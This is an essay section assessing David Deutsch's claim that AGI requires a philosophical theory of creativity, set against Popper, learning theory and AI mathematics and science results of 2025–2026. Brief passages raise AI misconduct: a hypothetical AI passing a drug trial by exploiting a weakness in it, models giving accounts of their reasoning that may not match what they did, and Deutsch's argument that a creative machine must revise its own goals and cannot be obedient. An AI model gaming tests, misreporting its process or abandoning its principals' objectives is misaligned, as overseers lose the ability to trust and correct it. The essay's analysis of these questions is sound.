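Rathmanner and Hutter defend the method with a guarantee that covers any sequence a program can generate. The probabilities that the learner gives to wrong symbols, summed over the whole infinite sequence, total at most K × ln 2, where K is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. For a 1,000-bit program the limit is about 693, so the learner's predictions must become almost perfect. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past. If the sequence suddenly changes character, the program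 that generates it is longer and the guarantee is weaker.

Solomonoff's learner is a serious answer to Deutsch's premise. It still only chooses among existing guesses, but those include every computable one. Deutsch can't easily reply that the truth about the world might not be computable, because he relies on the claim that a program can emulate any physical process.

However, no computer can calculate M. A program can produce better and better approximations from below, but it cannot determine how close they are. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the method as a "gold standard" and compare it to perfect chess, which one could play by examining every possible continuation if that were feasible. Programmers can approximate M by restricting the programs they consider or the time each may run, but then someone is again deciding what goes on the list, as with the two coins.

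Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, consider two other problems fatal. One is that the truth may be missing from the list of theories. For example, a world that contains a perfect Solomonoff learner is not computable, so it is not on that learner's list. The other is the problem of old evidence, which is how a theory can gain support from facts that people knew before anyone thought of the theory. A Solomonoff learner avoids this problem because it has every theory from the beginning, but this also means that no theory is ever new to it.

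Solomonoff induction also yields programs, and predicts from a weighted mixture of them. A program that reproduces the planets' positions might calculate them from a law of gravity or might contain a compressed table of them. Either way, the program does not come with a statement of what exists, though researchers may be able to recover one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. If they are right, the absence of a stated explanation does not show that a system contains none. Researchers would still have to show that an extracted explanation was new and did not come from the training data.

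### Machine learning as trial and error

Nielson and Elton, who are sympathetic to Popper, think machine learning is usually wrongly described as induction. They start from Donald Campbell's generalisation of Popper, which says that knowledge grows wherever a process varies the solutions to a problem and keeps the better ones. To train a neural network, a programmer sets its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) at random. The training program measures the network's error, calculates which small change to the weights would reduce it, makes that change and repeats these steps until improvement stops. The programmer also tries different settings for the whole procedure. Nielson and Elton count this as two nested loops of trial and error.

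They give naive Bayes, a simple classifier, as an exception, since it calculates its probabilities from the data by a fixed formula. Its error rate on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits is almost 20%, compared with 0.21% for a deep neural network. Even with naive Bayes, someone has to find useful starting assumptions by trial and error.

Deutsch's premise about Bayesian updating does not describe how most neural networks learn. But Nielson and Elton's definition is very broad. It covers a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that tries different directions until it finds a clear path. Deutsch would be unlikely to say that the paramecium had created an explanation. Nielson and Elton describe machine learning models as predictive heuristics that rarely take the form of explanatory theories and have no "reach". They point out that even a careful sample of swans in sixteenth-century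 Europe would have included only white ones, because black swans lived in Australia. To sample properly, one would first have needed the idea that location matters.

A second link between Popper and machine learning comes from the mathematics of when learning works. A class of rules "shatters" a set of data points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class fits the labels. The size of the largest set that a class shatters is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in every possible way, but never four, so their VC dimension is three. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) relates this to falsifiability: if a class has an infinite VC dimension, meaning that it shatters sets of every size, nobody can prove a probabilistic limit on its errors on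 new data.

David Corfield, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vapnik compared the VC dimension with a measure that Popper had proposed. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) reports, Popper asked only whether *some* set of a given size could refute a theory. No straight line or flat surface can separate three points in a row when the middle one is labelled differently from the ends, so Popper's measure for these classifiers is two in any number of dimensions. The VC dimension rises with the number of dimensions, because it requires that *every* set above a certain size could refute the class. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) proves that a finite VC dimension is a stronger condition than falsifiability.

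The parallel between the VC dimension and Popper's falsifiability is real, but it does little to answer Deutsch, who already thinks testability is too weak a standard. It also fits neural networks badly. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) objects that the VC dimension describes a whole class of functions, whereas Popper was concerned with single hypotheses, and that it ignores the steps by which training selects one function. The paper also cites work from 2017 suggesting that the measure is not meaningful for neural networks.

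### Specifying a new explanation

Trial and error needs a standard for what counts as an improvement, and Deutsch's remaining premise is that nobody can supply one for creativity. One can specify an ordinary program by listing the right output for each input, as a table of temperatures would for a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. In the *Aeon* essay, Deutsch imagines ordering a program that will produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen mass that physicists infer from its gravity. If the customer gave the programmers a list of acceptable explanations, none of them would be new, because the customer would have had to create them to write the list.

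LessWrong readers replied that a program could generate hypotheses, work out what they imply and compare those implications with existing data. Its programmer would need a way to test hypotheses but not a list of them, and people can often test ideas they could not have produced. For instance, a program that checks mathematical proofs can accept a proof that its programmer never imagined. So the dark matter example does not rule out training a program towards a testable objective.

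Deutsch can still argue that agreement with data is a poor test of an explanation, since endless variants of the Persephone myth also fit the data. He also thinks nobody can write down a complete test. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a program from a person through conversation, needs a judge who can already think. Humans could be the judges, but he sees no reason to expect that a program that fools them for longer is closer to being a person.

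The 2019 essay adds an argument about goals. According to Deutsch, programmers have improved chess programs since 1948 by increasingly restricting them to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a different game. Because it creates and revises its own objectives, he thinks a stream of external rewards would be "poison" to it. He also thinks a test for this independence would be paradoxical, like a school exam in disobedience.

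This argument conflates the ability to choose a problem with the ability to create a new explanation. A chemist can come up with a new explanation while working on a problem her employer assigned. She may well revise the question along the way, and a program that couldn't do this would lack something important. But a program that can't give up its final goal might still find new explanations while pursuing it. To rule that out, Deutsch would also have to show that useful revisions of a question can't serve a fixed goal, and the chess example doesn't show this.

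### Building what nobody can yet explain

Even if no one can specify creativity, a theory of it doesn't necessarily have to come first. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post broadly sympathetic to Deutsch, suggests that the practical work might come before the theory. It also notes that Popper doesn't say how to choose which hypotheses to try from a possibly infinite supply. His theory therefore leaves out much of what a programmer would need. Goertzel argued for practice by analogy to painting, which people did well long before they had a theory of it.

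*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post that follows Deutsch, claims that until we understand how humans create explanatory knowledge, "we cannot program that capacity". A commenter replied that we still don't know how humans produce language or prove mathematical conjectures, but we have built AIs that do both. Nielson and Elton similarly note that nobody knows how to write a really good face-recognition program by hand, but deep learning produces one.

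These examples refute the general principle that understanding has to precede building. Deutsch can answer that they all come with a usable test. The photographs are labeled with the right names, and a proof can be checked for validity. If creativity has no such test, success at recognizing faces doesn't show that training can produce creativity.

Evolution is a harder case for Deutsch, because it produced human creativity without a theory or specification of it. He even denies that evolution selected for innovation. He argues that there was almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, so a talent for innovation can have brought little benefit. In his view, evolution favoured people who could work out what others were doing, because they were better at preserving useful customs. On his own account, selection for one ability produced a much more general one. He gives no reason why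 training towards a testable objective could not do the same.

Deutsch also argues that relatively few genes must encode the difference between people and apes, and that AGI research may therefore lack only a single idea. A LessWrong reader objected that those genes might work only in combination with much that apes already have. Either way, trial and error can find this kind of small change to an existing brain.

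Deutsch considers evolving AGIs from ape-like programs in a virtual world. He says that if this succeeded it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because we don't know how to do it without causing vast suffering, or how to stop the new minds from settling into a culture that suppresses new ideas. This is a reason not to try it, but he doesn't say that it would fail, and so he concedes that someone could create an AGI without first understanding creativity.

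## What AI systems have done since, and how Deutsch reads it

In 2012 Deutsch and Goertzel disagreed about why nobody had built an AGI. Deutsch wrote in the *Aeon* essay that the field had made no progress in six decades and needed a breakthrough in philosophy. Goertzel answered that computers were too weak, that AGI research had very little funding, and that researchers had not yet made the many components of a mind work together.

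Goertzel was right about hardware and money. By March 2025, companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into computing hardware and the energy to run it (Fortune, 2025), and the resulting systems can do far more than anything that existed in 2012. He was less right about combining components, since most of the advance came from training one kind of neural network, the large language model, on more and more text. Combining components has mattered more since developers began connecting these models to search tools, memory and proof checkers.

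Nobody has produced the philosophical breakthrough, so either AGI doesn't need one or the systems that companies have built are not on the way to AGI. Deutsch holds the second view, which had some support in early 2025. Fortune cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. But the survey predates most of the results described below, and someone can doubt that scaling is enough without thinking that philosophy has to come first.

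### Deutsch on language models

Deutsch uses language models and likes them. On the podcast *Strange Loop* in 2025, he said that he writes perhaps twice as fast with their help, and that AI could speed up progress as printing and the internet did. He also said that this is "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. In December 2025 he told Angus Colwell of *The Spectator* that the AI community was nowhere near AGI and that existing language models were not the way to achieve it. He said that they can seem human, but that people also anthropomorphise their pets.

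In the *Strange Loop* interview, Gustav Söderström, Spotify's co-president, asked Deutsch whether the simplest explanation is that neural networks do what people do, since engineers had roughly copied the biological neuron and got output that looks like human work. Deutsch denied that the outputs are alike, but granted that people also do many things that create no knowledge. Adding 357 to 753 is mindless, he said, because the objective is well defined. But a gardener has no fixed idea of the garden and keeps guessing what it should be while working on it.

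When the hosts asked what a sign of AGI would look like, Deutsch said it would come in a book or paper, not in a machine. The text would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. He would rather see that theory than the AGI itself, which would be "just a person".

Deutsch accepted that something a machine does could be a sign of AGI when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed such a sign. This conflicts with the view that only a theory can be a sign of AGI.

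### Altman's question

On 24 September 2025 Altman was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. According to Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Mathias Döpfner asked him about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 figured out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so, what problems it had been thinking about and why it had decided to work on that one, but its output still looked like a language model's. He asked whether that would convince Deutsch, in a question Windows Central quotes at length. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," as SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports.

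The story matters to Deutsch as much as the solution. In a comment quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". He added that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than turning motivations into actions or prompts into output.

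Windows Central objected that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This is fair if AGI means competence across most tasks, but it doesn't apply to Deutsch's view, because he thinks anyone able to create one new explanation can in principle create any.

His answer is harder to reconcile with his own earlier position. He had said that a test for an AGI's independence would be paradoxical, and that we need a theory of creativity before we can build one. If GPT-8 would convince him, a company could build an AGI by training language models, and he could recognise it by its work, without anyone having written the theory. He can still predict that this won't happen, but something a machine does could now refute that prediction, which makes it a better conjecture by his own standards.

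Altman's test has a weakness, because language models are trained on many scientists' accounts of how they came to work on a problem and can write a similar account whether or not it matches what happened. People also misremember their reasons. A log of what the system tried, dropped and returned to would be better evidence than its own account.

### The mathematics of 2026

Deutsch made these remarks before the main AI results of 2026. His February 2026 interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, also came before them and dealt largely with whether AGIs would be more dangerous than humans.

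In mid-2025, AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra was found with an Anthropic model.

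On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had guided the company's model, Claude, towards an approach. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed on 25 November.

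The proof is one of many recent results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. This counts against the sceptics' claim that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which are easier to stumble on than proofs. The Jacobian counterexample doesn't seem to have been a lucky find either, since the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought it highly unlikely that brute force would turn it up.

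These results refute the claim that trained systems only recombine what people already know, unless "recombine" also describes most of what mathematicians do. Deutsch comes close to that claim when he contrasts creating knowledge with remixing it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture applied ideas from algebraic number theory to an elementary question in geometry. The number theorist Arul Shankar, quoted in Physics World, thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out, though one could also call it a remix. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the core technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture. In Deutsch's terms, the technique had reach, although people found the second use.

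The same disproof bears on a 2023 argument between Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Walker recorded in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch said that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will need. He argued that a person in 1900, if asked how to generate as much electricity as we want, would never have said that the answer lay in the uranium atom, and that a machine unable to think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker agreed that a creative machine must have no limits on its knowledge, but asked why it should have none on its goals. Deutsch replied that the machine would have to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and would need values it could change to do so, or it would get stuck. He concluded that a machine cannot be both creative and obedient.

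OpenAI's model was working on a question Erdős posed in 1946 when it found the idea it needed in a distant branch of mathematics. So Pinker was right about problems like this one. AI might still reach the dead end Deutsch described in research where the original question turns out to be the wrong one.

The results also don't refute Deutsch's premise about specification, because mathematicians can give the system a fixed criterion. Lean checks every proof by the same rules, and nobody has to judge whether the proof is interesting, so a system can make millions of attempts and discard the failures automatically. Deutsch claimed that nobody can write such a criterion for good explanations in general, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be evidence against that.

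The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 comes a little closer to what Deutsch has in mind. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to guess the rules and the goal and test those guesses by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%, which is some evidence for Goertzel's view that integration matters. Playing these games is conjecture and criticism on a small scale, and the models learned to do it well within eight months. But the designer of each game fixed its winning condition beforehand, and Deutsch's gardener has no such condition to meet.

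### Posing questions and forming concepts

Less than a week after the Riemann news broke, a fellow researcher told Olle Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026).

The charge doesn't apply to Deutsch, who was already asking in 2019 for machines that choose their own problems. But the colleague's standard is strange, because hardly any human mathematician has posed a question that important, and we don't conclude that the rest lack creativity.

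A more reasonable standard is whether AI systems introduce concepts that people then use. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, said after one set of results that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". The mathematician David Bessis uses his own career to explain why new concepts matter. He is known for solving the K(π,1) conjecture for a certain class of groups, but he writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the solution depended on a definition from his earlier, more innovative paper. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the one who wrote the definition.

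Theorems get the credit because everyone can see that they settle a question, whereas people learn the value of a definition only by using it. This makes it harder to train AI systems to produce good definitions, which is roughly the difficulty Deutsch raises about explanations. For the same reason, critics could miss a good concept in an AI proof for some time.

### Prediction without the law

Outside mathematics, the clearest evidence for Deutsch's distinction between prediction and explanation comes from an experiment with planets. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They wanted to know whether it had picked up Newton's law of gravity along the way. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to

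m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

The researchers adapted the network to predict forces and then searched for the formula that best matched its answers. They found formulas that made no physical sense, rather than Newton's law, and the formulas differed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned shortcuts that work for predicting positions but not for the closely related task of predicting forces.

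Deutsch would expect this result. A learner that had the law could have used it for both tasks. But the experiment is weaker evidence about what larger systems can do, since this network saw only orbits and could not propose a law, test it and try again. Kepler also described the orbits accurately without Newton's law, and Newton could start from Kepler's work.

### Criticism by machine

For Popper, someone also has to criticise the guesses. Kexin Huang, Ying Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system for this called POPPER. A user supplies a hypothesis, for example that a certain gene influences a disease. One language-model agent works out a measurable consequence of the hypothesis, and another tests it statistically on available data. The agents then design further tests.

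Each test yields a p-value, which is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if the effect does not exist. The system turns each p-value into a score and multiplies the scores. A common conversion is 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 scores 5, and two such results together score 25. A threshold of 10 limits the chance of accepting a false hypothesis to 10%. Huang and colleagues found that the system did about as well as human scientists on complex biological hypotheses, in about a tenth of the time.

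Popper would have objected to the name because the tests try to refute the assumption that there is *no* effect. Each success then adds support for the user's hypothesis, a kind of support he said did not exist. He would have liked the agents' ability to work out what a theory implies and look for evidence against it, but they still depend on someone else for the theory.

Choosing which ideas are worth testing is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one scored below it. The model below chance was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the title of her post. It scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3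 the same month.

The test has only 92 pairs. Someone tossing a coin for each would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from a guesser. The human figure also shows that experts disagree on nearly a quarter of the pairs. Still, the newer models showed no improvement here, despite having improved enormously at tasks with a checkable answer. If Deutsch is right that no fixed test captures the quality of an idea, we would expect training to help least on a task like this.

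The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a cause that doesn't depend on Deutsch's philosophy. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, which came out before the Riemann proof, reports his view that published mathematics consists of "tidied up proofs that hide the thought processes of their discoverers". Models are therefore trained on almost no record of which directions people abandoned, or why. A system fast enough to try everything also gains little from learning what to skip. If that is the cause, developers could try to fix it by recording the dead ends. Gowers said he would be satisfied by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which concerns how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three on a line.

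### Why a verified result may not be enough

In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) considers why human understanding matters if the results are correct. She thinks its defenders lose the argument once they treat understanding as a state of mind, because it then looks optional next to a proof or a cure. She asks instead what happens when a result goes wrong.

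Hullman takes her example from Tao. Suppose an AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness and a successful phase 3 trial, but no human understands how the system found it. Critics replied that a dying patient would obviously take it. Hullman answers that the system may have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it. Without knowing what the claim rests on, nobody would know where to look for the fault. She regards criticism and accountability as "the mechanics of knowledge production" rather than overhead.

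Deutsch could accept nearly all of this. Critics can attack an explanation of why the drug works at many points, but they can only check a bare result against the next trial. He would probably care less whether an author answers for the claim. Popper thought a theory in a book is knowledge whoever wrote it, and an unsigned explanation can be criticised like any other.

The danger is smaller in mathematics because Lean leaves much less room for exploiting the test, but the explanation may be missing. The Spectator Australia describes a good published proof as "a compact story that shows why something is true". Seventeen million lines of Lean, or even 76,000, are far more than most people will read. Mathematicians may extract the ideas over time, as they did within a week for the unit distance conjecture.

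### New theories in empirical science

The most direct evidence against Deutsch would be an AI system producing a new explanatory theory of something in nature. By early December 2026, no AI system had clearly done so, and quantum gravity remained unsolved.

The nearest candidate is from microbiology. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying how certain pieces of DNA, which spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, come to be in so many different species. In 2025 Google tested its "AI co-scientist", a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses, on the same question. Its top-ranked answer was that the shells attach to the tails of various viruses, each of which can infect different bacteria. The team had already reached this answer by experiment but had not published it.

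This is an explanation in Deutsch's sense, since it describes what exists and how it produces what biologists observe. It is also fairly hard to vary, because the tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter. But Penadés acknowledged that the pieces had already been published, including his own team's work on how these bits of DNA take tails from viruses. The system combined them to answer a question the biologists had chosen, and the evidence that it was right came from their laboratory.
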